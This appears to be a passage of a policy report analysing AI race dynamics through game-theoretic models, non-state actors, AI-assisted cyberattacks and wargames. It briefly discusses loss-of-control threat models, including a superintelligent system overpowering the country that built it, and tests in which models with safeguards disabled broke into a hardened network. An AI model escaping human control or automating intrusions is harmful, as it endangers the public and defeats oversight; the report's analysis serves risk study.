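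*Racing to Ruin* also considers firms that learn of a rival's pause only after a delay. If the delay is long, both may race until disaster, because neither expects the other to respond in time if it stops. Making pauses visible sooner helps, but it also reduces what each firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first.

The outcome depends on trust, meaning each firm's belief that its rival is rational rather than a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is middling, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. Somewhat faster detection can then remove the equilibrium in which they stop immediately, while much faster detection restores it.

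## When do governments choose to race?

Two governments face the same four states as two developers, but they have more to lose by slowing down. A developer risks its market, while a government may end up dominated by a rival. Whether governments race therefore depends on how they compare that danger with an AI catastrophe. Several models published since 2024 quantify this comparison, and changing one number can change which states the governments would stay in.

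### The reward for coming first

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the choice to four numbers. They work at RAND, an American research organisation. In their basic model, two governments choose once and simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI first. The four numbers are:

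- A, the value of building AGI first
- B, the value to the other country, which can still adopt the technology
- x, the chance that a government at the baseline pace comes first if its rival accelerates, which is below 50%
- c, the cost to each country if either accelerates, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers

If both governments choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. Accelerating alone raises that chance to 1 − x, a gain worth g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). If g is greater than c, the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, they are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both Nash equilibria, but both governments prefer mutual restraint.

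With the invented values A = 12, B = 2 and x = 0.2, g is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Leader's payoffs are as follows, and Rival's are the same with the roles swapped.

| State | Leader's payoff if c = 2 | Leader's payoff if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader races alone | 8 | 6 |
| Mutual restraint | 7 | 7 |
| Mutual race | 5 | 3 |
| Rival races alone | 2 | 0 |

When c is 2, Leader gains by leaving mutual restraint. When c is 4, it would lose by leaving, so restraint can last. But a mutual race can last too, because a government that slowed down alone would get 0 instead of 3.

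Raising c further would not end the race. Both countries face the full danger as soon as either accelerates, so a government whose rival is already racing can't reduce it by holding back and would only give up its share of the prize.

Abraham and colleagues apply the cost even when the slower, more careful country builds AGI first, which is a strong assumption. If the cost arose only when an accelerating country built AGI first, holding back would give Leader a 20% chance of preventing it. In the example, Leader would then hold back even against a racing rival if c were above 15.

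Their payoffs also determine how much a government must trust its rival before restraint is the better choice. A government that holds back always loses g, and it avoids a loss of c only if the rival holds back too. Restraint is therefore better when q, the chance that the rival will hold back, is greater than g/c. For Leader, whose g is 3, q must be more than 75% if c is 4, but only more than 10% if c is 30. If c is less than g, racing is better even if the rival is certain to hold back.

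Both governments also need to take the danger seriously. If Leader puts c at 4 and Rival puts it at 2, Rival will race whatever Leader does, and Leader will race in response. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments make the same assessment, and they list differing perceptions as something their model leaves out.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion because it leaves the danger out of the payoffs. In its model, a government's payoff is its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. Safety work slows capability growth, so each government does as little as it can. The coefficient doesn't affect this choice, because a government can't change its rival's capability by pausing. The race results from the assumption that governments ignore a danger that seems remote compared with defeat, which may be true of some governments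 but is the point in dispute.

### When the choice comes round again

Governments can revise their policies every year, so Abraham and colleagues add a repeated version of the game. Each round has some chance of AGI arriving, which ends the game. Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. If either country accelerates, both accelerate in every round after that, a strategy called a grim trigger.

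A government that defects now has a head start for only one round. In the example with c = 2, suppose the returns from ordinary AI are the same whatever the governments do. Mutual restraint then lasts if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below c/g, or two-thirds. With the same numbers, restraint was impossible when the governments chose only once.

A round is effectively the time a rival needs to notice a defection and respond. Better monitoring shortens it, which makes defection less rewarding. As AGI comes closer, though, even a short head start may be decisive, so the governments have the best chance of keeping an agreement if they make it early. For the agreement to hold, they must also not know which round will be the last. If they knew, both would race in that round, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

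Returns from ordinary AI can strengthen or weaken a government's restraint. A country that races alone may get better products and more income, which makes racing more tempting, but it may also suffer accidents and a public backlash, which would weaken that temptation.

RAND has also published a more pessimistic sequence of games. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with the United States and China in a single prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would give both the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which come from AGI breakthroughs), repeated play and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete.

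In a graph model, a wonder weapon can add an arrow leading to one government's dominance before the other government has time to respond. The option of a pre-emptive strike adds an arrow leading to war, and the government that is falling behind has the most reason to take it. Sabotage slows the race but does not make it safer, because neither country can tell whether the next attack will stop at its data centres.

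Repetition makes things worse in Root's sequence but can help in the model by Abraham and colleagues. One possible reason is that the threat of later punishment works only if there are later rounds. A government that expects a new weapon to settle the contest has little reason to fear what its rival will do next.

Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last game, where the dangers of misuse, misalignment and proliferation accumulate. A government might accept a 5% chance of catastrophe for a decisive lead. If racing carries that chance every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is about 40%. However, the cooperation Root describes supports non-proliferation, and two governments could agree to keep advanced AI away from everyone else while still racing each other.

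### Four worlds

A government that pauses may do more than avoid adding to the danger. If it still wins, the world gets a safer AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include this possibility when they ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a government's own interest. Their model uses five quantities:

- Δ, the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard, which is 0 if they are equal
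- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1
- C, the cost of losing control of superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1
- σ, the uncertainty about who will win
- s, the chance that the winner's AI is safe, which is 1 if the winner paused and 0.85 if it raced

The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, so it gets nothing if W is 1. Pausing in this model makes development slower and completely safe, but even if both governments pause, one of them eventually wins.

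When both governments choose the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>). Racing against a pausing rival improves a government's chances as much as adding 1 − s, or 0.15, to its capability. Two equally capable governments each have a 50% chance of winning if they choose the same policy. If only one races and σ is 0.1, its chance rises to 82%.

A government pauses when C is above a threshold. Write b for (1 − s)/σ and r for the chance that its rival would win if both chose the same policy. The two thresholds are:

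- if the rival pauses, C = W/(1 − s) × (1 − e<sup>−b</sup>) × r − 1
- if the rival races, C = sW/(1 − s) × (e<sup>b</sup> − 1) × r − 1

For equal governments with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, b is 1.5 and r is 0.5. The first threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59, and the second is 5.67 × 3.482 × 0.5 − 1 = 8.86. A cost of 1 is below both, and a cost of 5 is between them.

| State | Leader's payoff if C = 1 | Leader's payoff if C = 5 |
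|---|---|---|
| Leader races alone | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Mutual restraint | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mutual race | 0.28 | −0.33 |
| Rival races alone | 0.06 | −0.43 |

The first figure, for example, is Leader's 82% chance of winning multiplied by (0.85 − 0.15 × 1). At a cost of 1, each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. At a cost of 5, in the world they call Trust, each government would pause or race depending on which it expected the other to do. Leader would pause if it were only about 20% sure that Rival would pause too.

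Above 8.86, both governments pause whatever the other does, and the world is called Safe Harmony. The remaining world, Subversion, occurs only when the governments are unequal. Suppose Leader is ahead by 0.3 and C is 2. Leader pauses, because it still has an 82% chance of winning if Rival races, and racing would carry a 15% risk of ruining its own victory. Rival races, because that raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%, so the world settles in "Rival races alone".

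A clear lead can therefore help or harm. If C is 5, a lead of 0.3 solves the problem of trust, because Leader will pause whatever Rival does, and Rival prefers to pause if Leader does. If C is 2, the same lead tempts Rival to gamble on racing.

C measures how much worse a government considers catastrophe than domination by a rival. With W at 1, domination is worth 0, so a government that considers extinction no worse than domination has a C of 0 and races. A C of 5 means that catastrophe is five times as far below domination as a safe victory is above it. Officials who agree on the chance of losing control can still disagree about racing because they weigh these two disasters differently.

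The thresholds are also sensitive to quantities that nobody knows how to measure. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16, which moves equal governments with a C of 5 from Trust to Safe Harmony. Keeping σ at 0.1 and reducing W to 0.7 lowers them to 0.81 and 5.91. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formula always produces a winner, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins.

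When racing is more dangerous, restraint is easier to keep once both governments have chosen it, but dropping out of a race alone is harder. If racing brings a 30% risk instead of 15%, the first threshold falls to 0.58 and the second rises to 21.3. Dropping out gets harder because the model assumes that every sacrifice of safety brings a gain in speed, so a government that pauses alone falls further behind a reckless rival.

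Roussel and colleagues argue that C is rising. They cite a 2023 letter with over 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. These examples show growing concern, but C is a ratio, so a government that comes to see AI as both more dangerous and more valuable may be no readier to pause.

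### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) starts later, when two governments are close to deploying AGI. Tan finds that governments, like the firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, may go ahead at an expected loss.

The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case the first to deploy wins a prize, V. If it is unsafe, both countries lose D. Deploying costs I. If the second country gets nothing from the prize, a government compares two payoffs:

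- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected harm from catastrophe is the same whether or not the government deploys, so it cancels out, and the government deploys whenever πV is greater than I. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which governments deploy even though they expect a loss.

For example, suppose a catastrophe is 60% likely and would do 10 units of harm, the prize is worth 10 and deployment costs 1. Deploying first is worth 4 − 6 − 1 = −3, while letting the rival deploy is worth −6, so the government deploys. The rival's presence lowers the prize needed to justify deployment from 17.5 to 2.5.

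If the loss from a catastrophe were 20 instead of 10, a government without a rival would need a prize of at least 32.5 to justify deployment, but with a rival 2.5 would still be enough. The greater danger makes more of the governments' deployments loss-making, though it doesn't lead them to deploy at a lower prize.

The result assumes that if one government waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system. Tan defends this assumption on the grounds that the race is already under way, so the rival will accelerate by default. Abraham and colleagues instead ask whether to start a race. On the graph, they study departures from mutual restraint, while Tan studies a mutual race.

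The cancellation is exact only if the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose instead that the rival would also wait with probability q, and that both governments get 0 if they both wait. A government then does better to wait if q(1 − π)D is greater than πV − I. In the example, it does better to wait if q is above 50%. If the loss from the catastrophe were 100, it would do better to wait if q were above 5%. So the size of the catastrophe matters if there is any chance that the rival would wait too, and the larger the catastrophe, the smaller that chance needs to be for waiting to be the better choice.

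In Tan's model, governments are more dangerous when they distrust each other's safety standards. If Leader thinks its own AGI has a 40% chance of being safe and Rival's has a 30% chance, then with D at 10, deploying first reduces the expected damage by 1. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so Leader would deploy for almost any prize. In this case, a worse catastrophe does speed up the race. Tan sees the same reasoning among the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have justified building advanced AI partly by their rivals' failings. Two governments can each believe that their own AGI is safer than the other's, although at most one of them can be right.

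Tan also concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs. That follows if the rival's behaviour is fixed. But a disaster that visibly frightened both governments could make each more confident that the other would wait, and the model cannot represent that effect.

The remedies in Tan change the payoffs. Governments could guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, that share would have to be 46% to delay deployment until the two countries together expected to gain. Alternatively, a regulator could make the first to deploy post a bond of twice D and forfeit it if the system lacked a safety certificate. Tan accepts that nobody could post a bond of that size against global ruin. A smaller bond might restrain a company, but no authority could collect one from two rival governments.

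### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Advocates of a race usually say that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, so a government that wants to survive has to get it first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this premise and the assumption that governments are rational and well informed and put survival first. It argues that these same premises make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

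The first is war. If superintelligence would let Leader disarm Rival's nuclear forces, Rival has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Leader can avoid an attack only if Rival doesn't understand what is at stake, doesn't know how far the project has got, or thinks it can still win. A rival that didn't understand the stakes wouldn't be racing, so Leader would have no need to hurry. Hiding a project that needs enormous data centres and power supplies would be difficult. And if Rival thinks it can win, Leader's lead is too small for it to slow down for safety.

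If Rival's spies can steal Leader's research, racing won't keep Leader ahead for long. If better security stops them, Rival has more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control. Steady progress would give other countries time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage most likely requires a sudden leap in capability. A sudden leap would also leave developers the least time to work out how to control the system. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it.

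Even winning the race could endanger a country, because whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

They conclude that governments face a "trust dilemma", which is the coordination game described above. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each government and a mutual race is worth 1. Their text implies that racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0, though their table swaps these two values. A government with those payoffs should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will, which is why they say verification can be far from perfect and still be enough.

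The premises don't guarantee such a low figure, because it depends on how much worse a race is than restraint. In the example from RAND's payoffs with c = 4, the figure was 75%. A government that sees dominance as a prize, not only as protection, may not be in a trust dilemma.

The danger of war also depends on what Rival thinks Leader would do with its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leader that may be restrained or aggressive and a rival that can't tell which. The leader can send a signal before the rival decides whether to attack. A restrained leader may be able to prevent the war that Katzke and Futerman predict if it can find a signal that an aggressive one would not copy. An aggressive leader could easily make the same promises, so the signal would have to involve a sacrifice, such as giving up part of the lead.

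### If the rival races anyway

*The Manhattan Trap* includes an example in which racing is the better choice. The United States has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. The United States treats all these outcomes as equally bad, so it chooses the lower risk and builds superintelligence.

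The answer can change if extinction is worse than domination. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and count domination as a harm of 1 and extinction as a harm of k. The expected harm is 0.1k from building and 0.2 × (0.1k + 0.9), or 0.02k + 0.18, from holding back. Holding back is therefore better if k is above 2.25. Even if extinction and domination are equally bad, holding back is better if an agreement can bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

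Katzke and Futerman accept that a government in a trust dilemma should race if its rival is certain to race. Their argument therefore defeats only the case for starting a race, not for staying in one. In the four-worlds model, a government with a clear lead may still do better by holding back while its rival races. Evenly matched governments should hold back against a racing rival only in Safe Harmony, where catastrophe is much worse than defeat.

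Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think certainty about a rival is implausible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger argument, that the race between the United States and China began largely as a fiction that Western companies and investors promote for their own benefit. On this view, the real race is between American companies.

The evidence on China is mixed. Roussel and colleagues report that sceptics of a moratorium point to Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement shows that a Chinese company wants the technology, but it is weaker evidence that the Chinese government would sacrifice safety to get there first, or keep going if the United States stopped.

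Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty, but perhaps less than Katzke and Futerman suggest in *The Manhattan Trap*. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. But leading developers use the same chips and staff to build commercial products and their more powerful successors, so a government could help its companies race while denying that it had a project. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a ban would be harder to verify if training became more efficient or were spread over many sites.

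Other critics reject the choice between racing and pausing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. If it wouldn't, governments have less to fear from losing a race, and W is lower. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that faster development could stabilize relations between the powers. Frelinger and Mueller, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), want the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, instead of racing or restricting progress.

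A graph that gives each government only two choices has no node for building defences. Adding one could matter, because a government that can survive coming second gains less from racing. Its rival might still mistake new defences for preparations to attack.

### A government is not one player

All these models treat a country as one decision-maker with one set of payoffs. Abraham and colleagues assume that companies follow their government's priorities. Roussel and colleagues admit that policy comes from many people playing "nested games" inside each country. Tan's players are sovereign powers, but much of the paper's evidence concerns company behavior, such as OpenAI's 2024 decision to disband a safety team.

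A leader's interests differ from the country's partly because a leader's time in office is limited. Suppose the cost of racing, c, is 4, as in the example from RAND's payoffs, but a president expects half of it to come after leaving office. If the president counts only the other half, c drops to 2 and the coordination game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues make a similar point about America's four-year election cycle.

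A leader might also value victory far more than the country should if controlling superintelligence meant they could escape elections and courts. The domestic power that Katzke and Futerman see as a danger would then be a reason for the leader to race.

Companies have their own reasons to describe AI as a national contest. OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), and Google described a global competition that policy would decide. OpenAI has also argued that copyright restrictions would hurt America's chances against China, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. These companies may be right about China, but they also stand to gain from looser rules.

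Governments also influence developers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that in most of its games, governments raced by proxy, funding companies, buying their services or partnering with them. The government players tended to focus on competing with China, while the laboratories focused on fast development.

An analyst can show this on the graph of Leader and Rival by giving Leader's developers their own arrow from mutual restraint to "Leader races alone". Restraint then has to be stable for the developers too. In the graph's stability analysis, Leader held back because Rival would reply by racing. Developers might welcome that reply if it brought them subsidies and weaker regulation, so the threat of it may not deter them even if it deters the government.

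Adding actors can also make a race less likely. If Leader can race only when its president, legislature and developers all cooperate, any of them can prevent it. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026 without waiting for a treaty. The effect of adding actors depends on whether one actor can start a race alone or several have to agree.

A divided government may not rank its options consistently. For example, three groups with equal influence might have to choose between racing, slowing down alone and negotiating a pause. The defence ministry dislikes inspectors, the companies fear slowing down alone, and the legislature wants to act at once without relying on a rival it distrusts.

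| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Race | Slow down alone | Negotiate a pause |
| Companies | Negotiate a pause | Race | Slow down alone |
| Legislature | Slow down alone | Negotiate a pause | Race |

When three groups shape a government's policy, one majority may prefer racing to slowing down alone, another may prefer slowing down alone to negotiating, and a third may prefer negotiating to racing. Two of the three groups then want to change whatever the government is doing, so the policy may depend on who sets the agenda. A rival that saw the government reverse course might suspect deceit, even if every group had been open about what it wanted.

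The most useful map for a negotiator may be one that shows who can start or stop a training run. An agreement signed by a president is of little use if a developer can ignore it, or if the next president can withdraw from it before the rival has time to respond.

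## What do non-state actors change?

An agreement between two governments does not bind a criminal group that has a copy of the model. *Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) treats such groups as competitors in a race for AGI, alongside governments and corporations. The title refers to mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because neither would survive. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy thought this deterrent would not be enough to keep the peace between countries with AGI, partly because a government could use AGI to wreck a rival's economy or power grid.

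### Rogue actors since 2018

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy expected several governments to seek a strategic advantage through AGI, with catastrophic results unless international coordination improved. They saw that companies were already racing and predicted that some would compromise on safety to win. Both concerns still look reasonable. The United States and China have agreed to talk but have not agreed to limit development, and developers' pauses have been short.

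They warned that rogue individuals or small groups might build powerful AI themselves. They accepted that such groups might lack the resources, but thought it unwise to count on this. So far, resources have mattered a great deal. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that only highly capable governments could build their own AI models for hacking, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, writing about a statement by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, likewise expects most other groups to rely on commercial or open-source tools.

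In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combined hacking software with illegally resold access to commercial models or with cheap open models, which anyone can download. The most prominent program was Artex, written to help organisations test their own networks. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026), Artex lets people with little technical skill automate several stages of an intrusion, and some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. On 5 December the FBI warned of further campaigns, run with little human involvement, against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement (Hindustan Times, *FBI warns AI helping hackers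 automate attacks on US targets*).

These warnings show that more people can use existing methods, and use them faster. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that basic security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are not evidence that a rogue actor could build a frontier model, because training one is very different from finding a forgotten password in minutes.

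The newest models can do more than repeat known methods, though. The UK AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run and devised new techniques to do so. The median run with the better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost $168. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than intended. Even so, a criminal group could afford such runs. It lacks a model this capable without safeguards, but it could steal one or wait for an open model to become as capable.

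Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed an international agency with the power to stop unsafe AGI projects, but admitted that rogue projects would be harder to monitor. If rogue actors depend on models that others have trained, the agency could do much of this monitoring by checking how developers guard and release those models.

### Players, chance moves or a background hazard

An analyst can treat a non-state actor as a full player with its own preferences. In the example of Leader and Rival, suppose that Rival can't build a competitive model but has enough chips to run a stolen one. Without the thief, Leader can race without provoking a reply, so the outcome is "Leader races alone". If a thief would profit from selling the model to Rival, racing leads to a mutual race, which Leader likes less than mutual restraint. Mutual restraint is then stable under every rule except Nash's. Better security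 would remove the thief's arrow from the graph, so Leader would no longer have that reason to hold back.

A rogue actor that wants a catastrophe has a larger effect. Under sequential stability, the governments' ability to attack made no difference because neither wanted to attack, but this rogue actor would. States with racing are no longer equilibria, so only mutual restraint and the end states remain. But if two governments are already racing, neither has a reason to slow down first, because the other would keep racing and the rogue actor could still strike.

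This treatment assumes that the thief or rogue actor always succeeds. Analysts can instead draw the actor as a chance move, which has a probability but no preferences. Suppose Leader values racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3 and a mutual race at 2, as in the earlier example from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. If theft has probability p and turns racing alone into a mutual race, trying to race alone is worth 4(1 − p) + 2p = 4 − 2p. Leader therefore holds back only if p is above 50%, whereas a thief certain to succeed would always deter it.

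The number of thieves matters too. If ten groups each have an independent 5% chance of stealing the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. With twenty groups it is 64%, which is enough to deter Leader. But the groups would probably exploit the same weaknesses, so their chances would not be independent.

When thousands of people could do harm, drawing a separate arrow for each one is impractical, so the analyst can give each state of the graph a background hazard instead. Suppose 100 groups have a dangerous model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Over five years the cumulative hazard is 0.05, or about a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the number of groups doubles every year, the cumulative hazard over the same period is 0.31 and the chance is about 27%.

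A background hazard adds an arrow from mutual restraint to catastrophe, which the original illustration left out. Existing models can continue to spread after both governments stop training new ones, so restraint gets more dangerous the longer they take to reach a safe settlement. The analyst also has to split each node by how many groups have access. Arrows between these new nodes run only towards wider access, because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded.

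A background hazard seems the best fit for the attacks of late 2026, since many groups are using similar tools against many targets. But it doesn't respond to what others do, so it can't represent a gang that stops because the police are closing in, or one that switches targets when a company improves its defences. Modelling a known group with a likely buyer as a full player is more informative.

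### Theft, open weights and blame

Whether a theft shortens Leader's lead depends on what the thief takes. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon set up decoy systems, which recorded what appeared to be Artex agents hunting for credentials to commercial AI models and using stolen keys to pay for more searches. The developer can cancel a stolen key but not a stolen copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so only the theft of weights belongs on the arrow to a mutual race. Even then, Rival catches up only with the stolen version, and if it can't improve on that version, Leader's next model restores the lead.

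Open weights have a similar effect without any crime. Both criminals and governments use them. The NCSC has seen Russian hackers retrain open models for intelligence work instead of developing their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. How much a release helps Rival depends on the gap between the released model and the best model that Leader's developers keep private.

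Withdrawing a release achieves little. The original copy of Artex, hacking software that connects to AI models, disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. Other copies and a commercial edition remained available, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed installations. Downloaded model weights are just as hard to withdraw.

An attack can also start a race when governments blame each other for it. Hindustan Times reports that American officials increasingly suspect hackers linked to China used Artex to enter an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Agriculture Department. The agencies have not confirmed this publicly, and China denies it. Both criminals and state-backed groups use Artex, so its use does not show who the attacker was. The attacker's identity also complicates Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's example of the damage a small group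 could do. They cited the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, which the US government attributed to North Korea that December.

Suppose a criminal group attacks Leader while both governments are in mutual restraint, and Leader blames Rival. Leader now believes that the world is in "Rival races alone", so it starts racing, but it is actually the only one doing so. Rival sees this and joins in, and the world reaches a mutual race that neither government meant to start. In the example from RAND's payoffs with c = 4, Leader holds back only if it is more than 75% sure that Rival will too. An attack that lowered its confidence from 80% to 70% would be enough to make it race.

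A false accusation that a government launched a cyberattack is believable because governments often launch them. The UK's NCSC handles about four nationally significant incidents a week and traces most of them to hostile governments, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026).

Other attacks have led to calls for restraint. In late November an AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions cut millions of people off from online benefit services for days. The government had not yet said who was behind it, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. He was responding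 both to the attack and to research on how fast AI is improving. An attack with no obvious foreign culprit gives rival governments a common enemy, and they can agree to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors even while they distrust each other.

### Growing together

Non-state actors can also speed up a race by passing research between developers. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models what happens when AI helps to build better AI. For a single developer, the outcome depends on a reproduction number, R = χa/σ, where:

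- a is how much an improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later AI research
- χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment
- σ is how quickly further progress gets harder

If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, as an infection spreads when each patient infects more than one other person. If R is below 1, the effect fades. In Burtsev's main example, a is 3, χ starts at 0.5 and σ at 2, so R starts at 0.75. It rises slightly above 1 as more of the gain gets through, then falls as research becomes harder. In the basic model, extra spending speeds up progress but doesn't change R.

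For several actors, Burtsev replaces R with a matrix K, whose entries are K<sub>ij</sub> = g<sub>ij</sub>/σ<sub>i</sub>, where g<sub>ij</sub> is the boost that actor i's research gets from an improvement by actor j, and g<sub>ii</sub> is the boost from its own. The spectral radius of K, ρ(K), is the factor by which improvements eventually grow or shrink with each pass around the network. The network amplifies itself if ρ(K) is above 1.

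Suppose that each unit of improvement by one of two developers leads to 0.7 units of further improvement in its own research and 0.4 units in the other's (the numbers are invented). One unit then leads to a combined 1.1 units in the next round and 1.21 in the round after that. With only one developer, it would lead to 0.7 units and then 0.49. So the two can take off together, although neither could alone.

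If the transfer is only 0.2, ρ is 0.9 and improvements fade. An open-source community that does not build on its own improvements could never take off by itself. But if it joins the network, receiving 0.3 from each developer and giving 0.3 back to each, ρ rises to about 1.07, which is past the threshold.

Criminals who take improvements and return nothing can't raise ρ. Neither can a thief who only carries research from Leader to Rival. The theft makes Rival stronger, but ρ stays equal to the larger of the two countries' own reproduction numbers. For ρ to rise, research also has to flow from Rival to Leader, through publication, shared software or theft.

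Burtsev compares three networks, each with three actors. Effort is relative to the single-developer example, and delay is the time before an improvement speeds up further research.

| Network | Feedback | Effort | Delay | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | One laboratory exactly at the threshold, two below it; weak transfer | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
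| Open ecosystem | All three below the threshold; strong transfer | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | All three blocs below the threshold; uneven transfer, with ρ about 1.15 | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.4 |

The open ecosystem has the shortest interval between AGI and superintelligence despite the lowest effort, which would leave governments the least time to react. But all the strategic parameters are illustrative. Burtsev also changes effort, delay and transfer together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness. The years are measured from 2026 and depend on a baseline without feedback that reaches AGI in 2050. That date was chosen to match expert surveys and now looks late.

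Burtsev's model also fixes each network's effort in advance, whereas Gan's developers slow down when every finding is public, because haste no longer helps them win. Openness could therefore speed up research through transfer and slow it down by weakening competition, but neither model includes both effects.

Nobody has measured how much one developer's improvements raise another's productivity, so it is unclear whether today's developers are collectively above the threshold. Fast progress doesn't show that they are, because heavy spending can also produce it below the threshold, and a network that has just crossed the threshold may at first look the same as one still below it.

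## What happens when people play out the race?

A formal model contains only the moves its author thought of. In a played game, people play governments and companies and can try almost anything, and a facilitator decides what happens next. Each game traces one path through a graph that nobody has drawn in full. After enough games, analysts can see which sequences of moves recur.

### How Intelligence Rising works

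Much of the published evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, which began in 2017 as a free-form role play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 early events with 3 to 70 people each. Players chose roles ranging from presidents to think tanks and took four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In every turn they negotiated and chose private and public actions, and then the facilitator told them how the world had changed. Players were supposed to make some unlikely moves, but not too many. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten was supposed to be something the player gave only a 10% chance of happening in reality.

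The free-form games ranged so widely that their designers struggled to find patterns, so they added structure. Pairs of players ran the US government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. A technology tree showed which kinds of AI depended on which others, and a team rolled one die for each unit of research talent it put into a project.

In the later online version, four teams (two governments and two companies) choose their moves without knowing the others' choices. Each team gets two open-ended policy actions per turn and divides its research effort between two branches of technology. It can keep either choice secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once and updates each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and hacking strength. At the fourth and highest level of technology, a team can build what the designers call radically transformative AI, which includes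 AGI.

A state in this game consists of all the teams' resources, technologies, agreements and secrets. No single team controls which arrow the game follows to the next state, because that depends on what all four teams do and on the dice or the facilitator's judgement.

### One game, move by move

Players of an early online game published accounts of it. The American team spent six years of game time negotiating an agreement under which each government would police its own companies and everyone would focus on safety research. The early version had no inspector and did not bind companies that no player controlled.

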